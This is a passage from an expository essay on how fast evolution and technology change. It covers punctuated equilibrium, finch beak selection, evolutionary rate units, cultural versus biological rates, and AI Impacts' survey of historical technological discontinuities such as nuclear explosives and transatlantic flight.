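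Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer then asked how long the rise takes. In *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution* (2024), they took such scores for 23 regions, shifted them in time so that they overlapped, and fitted a single S-shaped curve. Complexity rose slowly at first, then much faster for roughly 2,500 years, and then levelled off. This is evidence against an even pace, but 2,500 years is about half the time since the first states appeared, which seems too long to call a burst. The method could also hide real bursts, because a single curve fitted to all the regions would look smooth even if each region had risen in several short jumps at different times.

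In 2020, Jaeweon Shin and colleagues reported a possible threshold in the same database. In their analysis, societies grow mainly in size until a certain point, then develop writing, money and other ways of handling information before growing much larger. As in the theory of policy, a limit holds back change until something removes it, but here the wait can last for centuries.

Gaps in the historical record make all such work fragile. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used Seshat to argue that social complexity rose fastest before people came to believe in gods who punish wrongdoing. Critics showed that the team had treated missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence that nobody held them. The team retracted the paper in 2021 but later reached a similar conclusion with revised data.

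### One label for several mechanisms

Researchers have applied the term "punctuated equilibrium" or a close variant to looms, budgets, companies, programming languages and the sizes of ships. Used this broadly, the term means little more than a sudden change after a quiet period. The original claim covered only rapid change that happens when a lineage splits, so most of the human examples fall outside it. In Jablonski's scheme, they are other combinations of tempo and mode.

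The divergence of languages is the closest match to speciation. When a group of speakers moves away, everyday conversation no longer evens out the differences between them and the people they left, much as interbreeding no longer mixes two separated populations. But people can also deliberately change their speech to sound different from their neighbours, which has no close counterpart in the formation of species. The evidence for bursts is also most disputed for languages.

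The other cases mainly share the pattern of long stability and short bursts. A government doesn't need to split to change its policy, and Baumgartner and Jones describe limited attention and friction as the causes. The looms changed in bursts because one new part made others possible. Something similar may be true of companies, since a new strategy often requires a new structure and different people in charge. The changes in looms and companies are more like changes within a single lineage than like speciation.

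Some apparent bursts need no special cause. Jablonski notes that the delay between the origin of a group of species and its expansion may just reflect exponential growth, which is barely visible while numbers are small. Anything else that doubles at regular intervals can give the same false impression of a burst.

A forecaster would look for different warning signs in each case, and the curve alone doesn't show which to watch. If splitting causes the bursts, the sign is a group breaking away. If friction causes them, it is a growing gap between a problem and the official response. If the parts depend on each other, it is a new component that others can build on. If the growth is exponential, measuring its rate is enough.

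### Gradualism and politics

People have also argued that views about the pace of evolution reflect political preferences. In *Punctuated Equilibria: The Tempo and Mode of Evolution Reconsidered* (1977), Gould and Eldredge wrote that palaeontologists had never seen gradual transformation in the rocks, and that the idea of gradual change expressed the "cultural and political biases" of nineteenth-century liberalism, which favoured slow and orderly reform.

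They were just as open about their own side, noting that Hegel's laws of change, which describe sudden transformations, were official philosophy in many socialist countries in a materialist version. They added that one of them, Gould, had "learned his Marxism, literally at his daddy's knee". Critics made use of this, as when the British palaeontologist Beverly Halstead suggested in *Nature* in 1980 that new exhibits at London's Natural History Museum were helping to promote a Marxist view of evolution.

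Gould brought political values into his scientific work. Prindle (2016), in *Stephen Jay Gould as a political theorist*, describes how Gould combined them with questions of method when criticizing intelligence testing and sociobiology. His upbringing may have made him more inclined to notice stasis and bursts, and Victorian liberalism may have made Darwin more inclined to expect slow change.

But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. A Marxist and a liberal can measure the same fossils and get the same results. Political preferences can still influence which questions people ask and how they interpret unclear evidence. That was a real danger when palaeontologists identified trends by eye, but it is much smaller in statistical surveys like Hunt's.

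The political reading also confuses different meanings of "gradual". Eldredge and Gould's bursts could last 50,000 years and consist entirely of small steps, so they are a poor model for a revolution. Even if every species had formed in a burst, that would not settle whether a country should reform its institutions slowly or all at once.

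## How fast selection works, in organisms and in culture

Darwin claimed that natural selection always acts very slowly. Biologists can test this claim without deciding whether evolution takes small steps or whether its pace is even. They measure how strongly selection acted on a trait and how much the trait changed in the next generation, and they relate the two with an equation from animal breeding.

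A breeder who wants larger animals lets only the larger ones breed. The selection differential, S, is the difference between the average of the animals that breed and the average of the whole population before selection. The heritability, h², is the fraction of this difference that the offspring inherit on average. The response, R, is the change in the population's average after one generation:

R = h² × S

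*Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (Gingerich, 2001) illustrates this with human height. Suppose taller people have slightly more children, so that the average parent, counted once for each child, is 1.7 cm taller than the average adult. If the heritability is 0.5, the next generation will be about 0.9 cm taller. Gingerich's students were about that much taller than his own generation. He shows that selection could produce a change this fast, but he doesn't claim that it did, since better nutrition could explain the difference.

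The equation allows a large response to selection. If a population has plenty of heritable variation in a trait and only a minority with unusual values of that trait breeds, the average can change a lot in one generation.

### A drought on Daphne Major

Peter and Rosemary Grant began studying the finches of Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos, in 1973. In 1977 hardly any rain fell. The medium ground finches soon ate most of the small, soft seeds, leaving mostly large, hard ones that only birds with deep beaks could crack. About 85 percent of the finches disappeared.

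Peter Boag and Peter Grant reported in 1981 that the average beak depth was 9.42 mm before the drought and 9.96 mm among the survivors, a selection differential of 0.54 mm. Boag had estimated the heritability of beak depth at about 0.8 by comparing young birds with their parents. The breeder's equation predicts a response of 0.8 × 0.54, or 0.43 mm, which is 4.6 percent of the original depth. The birds that hatched in 1978 had beaks 4 to 5 percent deeper than the average before the drought.

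Darwin thought nobody could see changes from natural selection until ages had passed, but the Grants saw one within two years. His reasons for expecting slow change hardly applied on Daphne Major, where conditions changed within months and some birds already had deep beaks.

The change also didn't last. After exceptionally heavy rain in 1983, plants with small seeds covered the island, and when dry weather returned, birds with smaller beaks survived better.

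### Darwins, haldanes and a whale

To compare finches with other animals, biologists need a common unit. In 1949 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested one, the darwin. A trait evolves at one darwin if it grows or shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.72, in a million years. The rate is

ln(x₂ / x₁) / t

where x₁ and x₂ are the averages at the start and end, and t is the time between them in millions of years. Haldane calculated that horses had evolved at about 0.04 darwins, over periods of 5 to 14 million years. The finches' beaks went from 9.42 to about 9.85 mm in two years, which is roughly 22,000 darwins.

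Haldane also thought that the generation was a more suitable unit of time, and that biologists should compare any change with the existing variation, since selection works on it. Gingerich followed this advice in 1993 and named the resulting unit the haldane, a change of one standard deviation per generation. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals differ from the average. For beak depth in these finches it was about 1 mm, so a response of 0.43 mm in one generation is about 0.4 haldanes.

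Some changes that look sudden on a family tree are slow when measured in darwins. Pagel and colleagues inferred that a group of baleen whales grew nearly a hundredfold in mass along a branch lasting 7.6 million years. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, and dividing it by 7.6 million years gives a rate of about 0.6 darwins. Because mass grows roughly with the cube of length, the whales' length changed at about 0.2 darwins, around a hundred-thousandth of the finches' rate.

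The result is similar in haldanes. Gingerich puts the standard deviation of body weight within a mammal species at about 0.15 on a natural logarithmic scale, so a hundredfold increase is about 30 standard deviations. If a whale generation lasted 20 years, the branch spans 380,000 generations, and the rate is less than 0.0001 haldanes. Even if all the change happened in 1 percent of that time, it was far slower per generation than the change in the finches.

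So the whales' growth doesn't require unusually strong selection. But these figures don't show that whales evolve 100,000 times more slowly than finches. The whale figure is an average over 7.6 million years, which may include fast change, long standstills and reversals, while the finch figure comes from two unusually eventful years. The finch rate would have been much lower if the Grants had published only the net change over several decades.

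### Why rates fall as the interval grows

The same problem affects almost every comparison of evolutionary rates. *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021) reviews estimates of how fast DNA changes, how fast traits change, and how fast lineages split. In all three cases, the highest rates were measured over the shortest intervals.

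A likely explanation is that changes in opposite directions cancel out over longer intervals. Many of the shortest intervals are recent, so evolution could instead be speeding up, but this is less likely. Harmon and colleagues doubt it because fossils from the distant past also show faster change when the samples are close together in time.

In a random walk, net change grows only with the square root of time, so a trait that moves up or down by one unit each year will typically be about 1,000 units from its starting point after a million years. Its rate measured over the million years is therefore a thousandth of its rate over one year, even though it moved one unit every year. If the trait instead fluctuates around a fixed value, its net change doesn't grow at all, and the measured rate falls even faster as the interval gets longer. The table gives the typical rate in units per year.

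| Interval | Steady trend | Random walk | Fluctuation around a fixed value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 years | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 years | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million years | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

On a log-log plot of rate against interval, a steady trend gives a slope of 0, a random walk a slope of −0.5, and fluctuation around a fixed value a slope of −1. Gingerich checked this against an experiment in which Douglas Falconer bred mice for 23 generations. The slopes were −0.24 in lines that Falconer selected for large size and −0.15 in lines selected for small size, both fairly close to a steady trend. In control lines, where he chose the parents at random, the slope was −0.84.

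Gingerich found a slope of −1.05 for a large collection of short-term studies and −1.02 for fossils. He interpreted these slopes to mean that most species fluctuate around a fixed value. He then extended the lines back to an interval of one generation and estimated that traits typically move by about 0.2 standard deviations or more in one generation. Falconer's selected mice moved by only 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations per generation.

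Gingerich proposes an explanation for why evolution can be fast from one generation to the next but slow over millions of years. The smallest mammals weigh about 3 grams and the largest about 100 tonnes, a range of roughly 100 standard deviations. If lineages started in the middle and changed size at random by 0.1 standard deviations per generation, they would fill the range in about 65,000 generations. Mammals have had around 10 million generations since their modern orders appeared, so for more than 99 percent of that time they would have had no new sizes to reach. He concludes that ordinary small steps should produce long stasis and short bursts if the steps are fast and the limits are narrow.

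This fits some of the evidence on body size. *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts* (Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues, 2011) combined more than 8,000 measurements from field studies, fossils and comparisons between living species. Over intervals of less than about a million years, body size often changed quickly, but the changes stayed within limits and did not accumulate. Over intervals of 1 to 360 million years, species diverged more the longer they had been separate. The best-fitting model combined limited fluctuations with rare, large bursts. Uyeda and colleagues suggest that the bursts reflect permanent moves to a new way of life.

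### How much of the pattern is noise?

Some of the fast short-term change may not be evolution. Every measured difference between two samples includes some error, for instance because researchers measured too few specimens. This error doesn't grow with the time between samples, so dividing it by that time produces a higher apparent rate over shorter intervals. Suppose two samples from an unchanging population differ by 2 percent by chance. If they are a year apart, the population appears to evolve at about 20,000 darwins, nearly as fast as the finches. If they are 1,000 years apart, the apparent rate is 20 darwins, and at a million years it is 0.02.

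O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, argue that such errors produce most of the pattern. They modelled the measured rate over an interval t as

h/t + mt + b

The term h/t represents error, b is a constant rate, and mt allows the rate to rise or fall with time. In five sets of data, including rates of DNA change and of extinction, the error term dominated at short intervals, and the other two terms became important only at long intervals.

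O'Meara and Beaulieu also took 5,886 of the body-size comparisons that Uyeda and colleagues had compiled and randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals, so a change between two dinosaurs might be paired with an interval of one summer. The model explained 86.9 percent of the variation in the real rates when they fitted it to the real data, and an average of 85.6 percent when they fitted it to shuffled data.

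This is strong evidence that we can learn very little from the falling line, but weaker evidence that error causes it. Shuffling removes any link between the amount of change and the time it took. A species that fluctuates around a fixed value has no such link to begin with, so shuffling would hardly alter its pattern either. Harmon and colleagues had already warned that the lack of a link does not show whether bad measurements or real evolution is responsible. O'Meara and Beaulieu accept that they can't say how much of the scatter in their data is natural.

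De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, make the arithmetic explicit. On logarithmic scales,

slope of rate against time = slope of change against time − 1

A slope of −1 therefore only means that the amount of change is unrelated to the interval. In six data sets, differences in interval length alone accounted for more than 99 percent of the relationship between rate and time. Plotting the amount of change itself against time avoids the problem.

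This weakens Gingerich's estimate for a single generation. When the slope is −1, extending the line back to one generation gives only the typical difference between any two samples, including error and change that took much longer. Traits may well change by less than 0.2 standard deviations in a normal generation. This problem doesn't affect the finch result, because the researchers measured hundreds of birds and the offspring changed by about as much as the breeder's equation predicts.

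The safest remedy is to compare rates over equal intervals. O'Meara and Beaulieu cite a study of bird extinctions that used 100-year windows throughout and, contrary to expectation, did not find the highest rate in the present. For long timescales, *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* instead recommends measuring the variance of change per unit of time, which stays constant in a random walk but requires larger samples to estimate well.

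### What culture can do without

Several things limit the speed of genetic evolution in animals. They get their genes only from their parents, and a useful gene cannot spread until its carriers are old enough to breed. Mutations occur regardless of whether they would be useful, and distant species hardly ever exchange genes. Cultural evolution, the change in practices, artefacts and ideas that people learn from each other, is much less constrained in all these ways. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, notes that people also learn from teachers, neighbours and peers, and deliberately modify what they have learned before passing it on. Inventors also combine parts from unrelated technologies.

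The waiting time alone makes a large difference. The arithmetic for the spread of a gene also applies to a practice, with a round of copying in place of a generation. If the ratio of users to non-users starts at q₀ and ends at q₁, and s is the practice's advantage, the number of rounds is

n = ln(q₁ / q₀) / ln(1 + s)

The rounds can differ greatly in length. The table shows how long a variant takes to spread from 0.1 to 99.9 percent of the population.

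| Advantage per round | Rounds needed | At 20 years a round | At 1 year a round | At 1 month a round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,390 | about 27,800 years | 1,390 years | 116 years |
| 10% | 145 | 2,900 years | 145 years | 12 years |
| 100% | 20 | 400 years | 20 years | 20 months |

A gene with a 1 percent advantage would take nearly 28,000 years to spread through a human population, while a habit with the same advantage that people copy once a month would take little more than a century.

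Practices can also have much larger advantages than genes usually do. A human gene with an advantage of 100 percent would have to double the number of surviving children its carriers have. But a teacher can pass on a technique to thirty pupils in a year, and a printed recipe can reach thousands of cooks in a day.

Directed change also speeds up evolution because it doesn't need differences between individuals, as selection in the breeder's equation does. If every finch had the same beak, the survivors would be no different from the dead, so S would be zero and beaks wouldn't change until a mutation appeared. Potters who all make the same poor pot can still each improve it. If each generation of potters closes 5 percent of the gap between the present pot and the best one, half the gap is gone after 14 rounds of learning, even if nobody's pots are more popular than anyone else's.

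*The Creative Process of Cultural Evolution* (2017) argues that Darwin's theory is the wrong model for culture. Once one cup has a handle, for example, all later cups can have one. On this view, such acquired changes accumulate orders of magnitude faster than changes due to selection among variants and overwhelm them. This is a good argument that culture can change very fast without selection, but it doesn't show how fast culture usually changes, because people may refuse a useful innovation, fail to learn it, or be unable to afford it.

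### What slows culture down

Perreault gives examples of techniques that hardly changed for centuries. Hunter-gatherers in northern Asia started to make microliths, very small stone blades, about 17,000 to 18,000 years ago and kept them in their toolkit for more than 3,000 years. Japanese smiths have made swords in essentially the same steps for almost 700 years.

The formula for spread assumes perfect copying, but difficult skills spread more slowly because some learners fail. If a fraction f of learners fail to master a technique in each round, the ratio is multiplied by only about (1 + s)(1 − f) per round. With an advantage of 1 percent and a failure rate of 2 percent, the technique dies out, even though everyone who masters it is better off. A technique also spreads more slowly if people learn it mainly from their parents, as Buckley and colleagues describe for weaving, because each round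 then takes a human generation.

Conformity has a less obvious effect. In a model that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published in 1985, people are disproportionately likely to copy what most others do. If a variant also has a small advantage s, the share p of people who use it changes in each round by roughly

p(1 − p)[s + D(2p − 1)]

where D is the strength of conformity. With an advantage of 1 percent and D at 5 percent, the variant loses ground whenever fewer than 40 percent of people use it. Above 40 percent it spreads, and conformity now helps it. When 90 percent use it, it spreads five times as strongly as it would from its advantage alone. Conformity can therefore hold back a useful practice for a long time and then make the change abrupt, which is a threshold effect. Groups may also punish members who break with custom, or keep a custom because it distinguishes them from their neighbours.

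The speed of cultural change also depends on people's attitudes to novelty. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) describes models in which people prefer either old or new variants. A preference for old variants keeps established ones in place for long periods, while a preference for new ones produces fashions, which rise quickly and soon fade. Fashion makes a culture seem to change quickly from year to year, but if old styles keep returning, the net change over fifty years may be small.

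Sunk investment slows change even when people know a new technique is better. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and a little over half in 1919. By the formula for spread, electric power gained on its rivals by roughly 17 percent a year over those two decades. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that much of the delay came from existing plants, in which a central steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. While this equipment still worked, owners had little reason to scrap it.

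### Arrowheads against animals

Some processes speed up cultural change and others slow it down, so its usual speed has to be measured. Perreault made the first systematic comparison of cultural and biological rates of change. He collected 573 cultural rates from archaeological studies, mostly from North America, of things such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pottery and the depth of pit houses. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals, all measured in darwins.

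The cultural rates also fell as the interval grew. Perreault points out that this may partly explain why culture seems to have sped up, because archaeologists usually measure change over shorter intervals in recent periods. Anyone who compares change in the last decade with change in the Stone Age has to account for this before claiming an acceleration.

Perreault therefore fitted a line to each group and compared them at equal intervals.

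| Interval | Typical change in artefacts | Typical change in animals | Ratio of the rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 month | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% | 5.7 |

Culture changed only 50% faster than animals over one year, but the gap was wider over longer periods. By De Lisle and Svensson's rule, Perreault's slopes imply that change in artefacts grew with roughly the 0.4 power of time, close to the 0.5 of a random walk. Change in animals grew with roughly the 0.2 power, which is closer to stasis. On this evidence, artefacts outpaced animals over a thousand years mainly because their changes accumulated more, rather than because they changed much faster in any one year.

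Later work on noise affects Perreault's comparison. If errors of around 1 percent dominate both groups at very short intervals, the two lines should meet there, as they do. The figures for a month and a year are therefore doubtful, and the difference over 1,000 years is more reliable. That difference may even be too small, because when one style of arrowhead suddenly gives way to another, archaeologists often can't tell whether the residents changed what they made or newcomers replaced them. Perreault tried to use only places where the same population had stayed, so he probably missed some of the fastest changes.

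### Pop songs against finches

Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues reached a different result in *The Pace of Modern Culture* (2020). Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes their four collections:

- 17,094 songs from the American charts, from 1960 to 2010
- 2,210 car models sold in the United States, from 1950 to 2010
- 2,203 novels from 1840 to 1890
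- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*, from 1960 to 2008

The researchers measured traits such as loud guitars, engine power and the topics of novels, and compared their rates of change with those of well-studied animals, including Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail. The rates were broadly similar. ZME Science reports that about a quarter of the cultural traits tended to return to an average value. Leroi gives the example of guitar rock, which goes out of fashion, sounds fresh again after a few years, and comes back because musicians still know how to play it.

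The two studies compared culture with different samples of animals. Lambert and colleagues chose animals that biologists had studied in the hope of seeing evolution happen, and these probably represent the upper limit of its speed. Perreault's 503 rates came from a much wider range of animals. Over 50 years, roughly the length of the series of songs and cars, his fitted lines imply rates of about 2,100 darwins for artefacts and 650 for animals. Choosing animals that evolve unusually fast could easily close this threefold gap, since individual animal rates vary by far more than that.

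The measured rate also depends on the unit. Lambert and colleagues used haldanes, which measure change in standard deviations. Perreault used darwins, which measure proportional change, because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations. If the average lengths of cars and arrowheads both grow by 2 percent in a year, their rates in darwins are equal. But if the standard deviation is 10 percent of the average length for cars and 5 percent for arrowheads, the cars have changed by 0.2 standard deviations and the arrowheads by 0.4. Things that vary a lot, such as songs and novels, will therefore tend to have lower rates in haldanes.

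Haldanes also require a generation length, and a song has no obvious one. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Leroi suggests about a year, the time it takes to write, produce and release music that another song has inspired. Perreault objects that most of the animals also breed about once a year, and that culture should be compared with a species that breeds as slowly as humans do. In his own data, when he counted change per generation and used 20 years for humans, artefacts changed faster than animals over every interval. Leroi agrees that even the slowest of his cultural objects changes faster than human biology. They therefore disagree mainly about which animals to use as the standard. Perreault's comparison is the relevant one for explaining how people adapted to the Arctic within a few thousand years, while Lambert's is better for judging whether modern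 culture changes as fast as it feels.

The choice of traits probably explains some of the difference too. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates in different world regions* found that some kinds of traits consistently change faster than others, so the average rate depends on which traits are sampled. Arrowhead length and the topics of medical articles have little in common, so a single rate is unlikely to describe both.

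Perreault cautions that his results may not extend to institutions, social norms or the performance of information technology. Lambert and colleagues had no data on computers or phones, but Leroi expects that computers evolve very fast compared with any organism.

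## How often technologies jump ahead of their trend

How often technologies jump ahead of their trend is a separate question from how fast they change. Even a slow-changing technology can surprise a forecaster if it suddenly does far better than its past trend.

AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, has looked for such surprises in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials become superconductors. The group calls a single advance well above the trend a discontinuity, and measures its size in years of progress at the previous rate.

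### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a way to calculate how many years an advance jumped ahead of its trend. A researcher decides whether the earlier records rise in a straight line or exponentially, and works out the average yearly progress. The researcher then finds how many years of progress at that rate the advance represents, and subtracts the years that passed since the last record.

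Suppose the best machine of some kind produced 100 units a day in 1900, 200 in 1950 and 800 in 1960. If the earlier trend was linear, daily output had been growing by 2 units a year. At that rate, the increase from 200 to 800 would have taken 300 years. It took 10, so the discontinuity is 290 years. If the trend was exponential, output had been doubling every 50 years. The same increase is two doublings, which would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 90 years.

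AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years ahead of the trend, and moderate if it is between 10 and 100. The machine of 1960 is a large discontinuity on one trend and a moderate one on the other. The group treats a trend as linear unless it curves upward. In doubtful cases it leans towards an exponential, which makes the jumps smaller.

Because the measure subtracts the elapsed years, progress can be very uneven and still count as on trend. If a record stands for a century and then rises by a century's worth of progress at once, the discontinuity is zero. The same is true of a government that ignores a problem for nine years and catches up completely in the tenth.

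Measuring jumps in years also gives more weight to those in slow fields. A sudden doubling counts as a 1,000-year jump if performance had been doubling every millennium, but as a two-year jump if it had been doubling every two years. A technology whose performance doubles every two years would have to improve more than a quadrillionfold at once to jump a century ahead.

Many of the historical series are so short or noisy that almost any new point would deviate from the trend. A researcher therefore judged whether each discontinuity clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls those that did "robust".

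### Ten events in 38 trends

AI Impacts found 63 events that put progress on some measure at least ten years ahead of its past trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten that produced large and robust discontinuities.

| Event | Date | What jumped | Size in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
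| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
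| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

On average, each trend had a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity. At that rate, a trend has about a 5 percent chance of having one over 50 years. But because these jumps are so big, they accounted for an average of 14 percent of all the progress in a trend.

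Some famous inventions are missing from the list. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's cotton gin was only 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast when doctors began to use it widely. Printing had a clearer effect on the growth rate of book production than on its level. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before printing and every 43 years afterwards.

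Changes in the growth rate are closely linked to jumps. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 ceramic and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace suggests a discontinuity may be a warning of more fast progress to come, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

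The method probably accounts for part of the link. AI Impacts usually keeps the old trend until two advances in a row have beaten it. If progress becomes ten times faster and the next record comes two years later, that record represents 20 years of progress at the old rate, so the group would report an 18-year discontinuity even though the only change was an acceleration. A jump also doesn't always lead to more progress. After about a century of record-breaking pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

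### Nuclear explosives

The strength of an explosive is usually given relative to TNT. Gunpowder scores about 0.5, and by 1940 nobody had made an explosive that scored 2. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, scored about 4,500.

Going from 0.5 to nearly 2 had taken about a thousand years, or roughly 500 years per doubling. At that pace, the 11 further doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken more than 5,500 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the discontinuity at around 7,000 years, and at more than 3,000 on the other trends the group tried.

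The main reason is that nuclear weapons release energy through a new physical process. Chemical explosives rearrange the bonds between atoms, while nuclear fission splits the nucleus, which releases millions of times more energy per kilogram. Fat Man split just about one kilogram of plutonium, and it scored only 4,500 because the whole bomb weighed nearly five tonnes.

Nuclear weapons also depend on a threshold. When a nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. In a small lump of plutonium, most of the neutrons escape through the surface. The reaction soon dies out if each fission causes an average of 0.9 more, but if each causes two more, about 80 rounds are enough to split a kilogram. The critical mass is the amount of material at which the reaction just sustains itself.

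Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that people often confuse critical mass with the jump in the history of explosives. Critical mass explains why a pile of material suddenly becomes reactive as somebody adds to it. AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump in explosives to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. This seems right, but critical mass probably helps explain why there were no steps in between. Half a critical mass doesn't make a weaker bomb, so engineers could not work their way up from 2 to 4,500 through a series of slightly better nuclear explosives.

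Physicists could predict the atomic bomb from their knowledge of the nucleus, though nobody could have predicted it from the history of explosives. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* dates the general belief that such weapons were plausible to about 1939, the year after chemists in Berlin first split uranium. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. This sudden spending may not have been the underlying cause of the jump. The government may have spent so much because physicists had already told it that a jump was possible, and a small yearly budget would have been pointless if the first bomb required enormous factories.

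The jump does not appear in the cost of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that an additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including a share of the development costs. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison favours TNT because it leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb, but it gives no sign that nuclear explosives were much cheaper at first.

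AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for every small improvement. Explosives only partly support this, because air forces cared a great deal about weight as well as cost, since a nuclear weapon let one aircraft deliver in a single flight what would have taken about two thousand loads of TNT.

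### Across the Atlantic by air

Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919. Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner in regular service, and the record rose in small steps from about 10 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) reports a discontinuity of 351 years, meaning that the flight raised the record by as much as 351 years of progress at the earlier rate would have.

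The speed of aircraft had made no such jump; they had been unable to cross the ocean before. In AI Impacts' series of airspeed records, which begins in 1903, the first jump of more than ten years' progress came in 1956. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909, so if it could have flown the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But its longest flight covered less than a thousand feet, and a non-stop crossing required at least 1,600 miles.

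For the next 16 years, aircraft speeds rose much faster than ship speeds, but this progress didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until aircraft range reached 1,600 miles. The record then jumped by all 16 years of progress at once. This is a threshold effect, in which fairly smooth trends in speed and range produce a sudden change in a third measure. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown, an American flying boat had crossed with stops. It flew more than half the distance in a single stage of about 15 hours, but the whole trip took more than ten days, longer than by liner.

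A forecaster who looked only at ships would not have predicted the flight, even though aircraft were already faster than ships and their range was growing. The *Daily Mail* newspaper had offered a large prize for the crossing before the First World War, so some people evidently thought it would soon be possible.

The size of the jump is less certain than the figure of 351 years suggests, because it depends on whether the earlier growth in speed is treated as linear or exponential. Liners had gained about a quarter of a knot a year, and at that rate another 80 knots would have taken about 340 years. But if one treats the same rise, from 10 to 26 knots, as exponential growth of 1.4 percent a year, ships would have reached 106 knots in about a century, and the flight would be only about 90 years early. The jump would still be remarkable but would no longer count as large.

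### Across the Atlantic by rocket

Until the late 1950s, a weapon could cross the ocean only as fast as a crewed ship or aircraft. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts its speed at about 10,000 knots, about 500 years ahead of the previous trend. By Grace's rough calculation, the minimum time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from around 14 hours to 24 minutes.

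Range was again the threshold, but for a ballistic missile, range and speed are the same problem. The engine burns for only a few minutes, and the missile coasts the rest of the way like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile that leaves at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance of

R = v² / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To travel 3,000 kilometres, roughly the shortest crossing, it must leave at about 5.4 kilometres a second. Its average speed over the ground is then about 7,500 knots, close to Grace's own estimate of 7,000. A slower ballistic missile would fall into the sea. So the first one to cross had to be many times faster than any aircraft of the period.

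The jump was therefore easier to foresee than the one in 1919. Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944 had a range of only about 200 miles, but it reached around 3,100 knots, more than ten times the speed of the record transatlantic aircraft of 1945. Anyone who expected rockets to reach intercontinental range could calculate how large the jump would be. The date was harder to predict, though American air force leaders in the 1940s forecast it fairly well. According to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*, they saw the missile's potential but expected bombers to dominate for another ten years.

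In both cases, a new technology was improving faster than the old one and was already better on the recorded measure, but some other shortcoming kept it from competing. The longer such a technology is kept out, the bigger the jump when it enters. These jumps are harder to predict than they look in hindsight, because a forecaster also has to pick the right newcomer, and some promising technologies stall before they overcome the shortcoming.

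### Ships and the choice of curve

The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long series for the largest ships of all kinds, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships, which had been close to the overall size record a few years earlier. By that comparison, the ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. The warships had eleven moderate discontinuities in one measure of size and six in another.

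All the warships' jumps disappear on a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern*'s shrinks to 11 or 13 years. A hyperbola grows faster than an exponential, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and it reaches infinity at a definite date. The invented machine from earlier shows the effect. The curve

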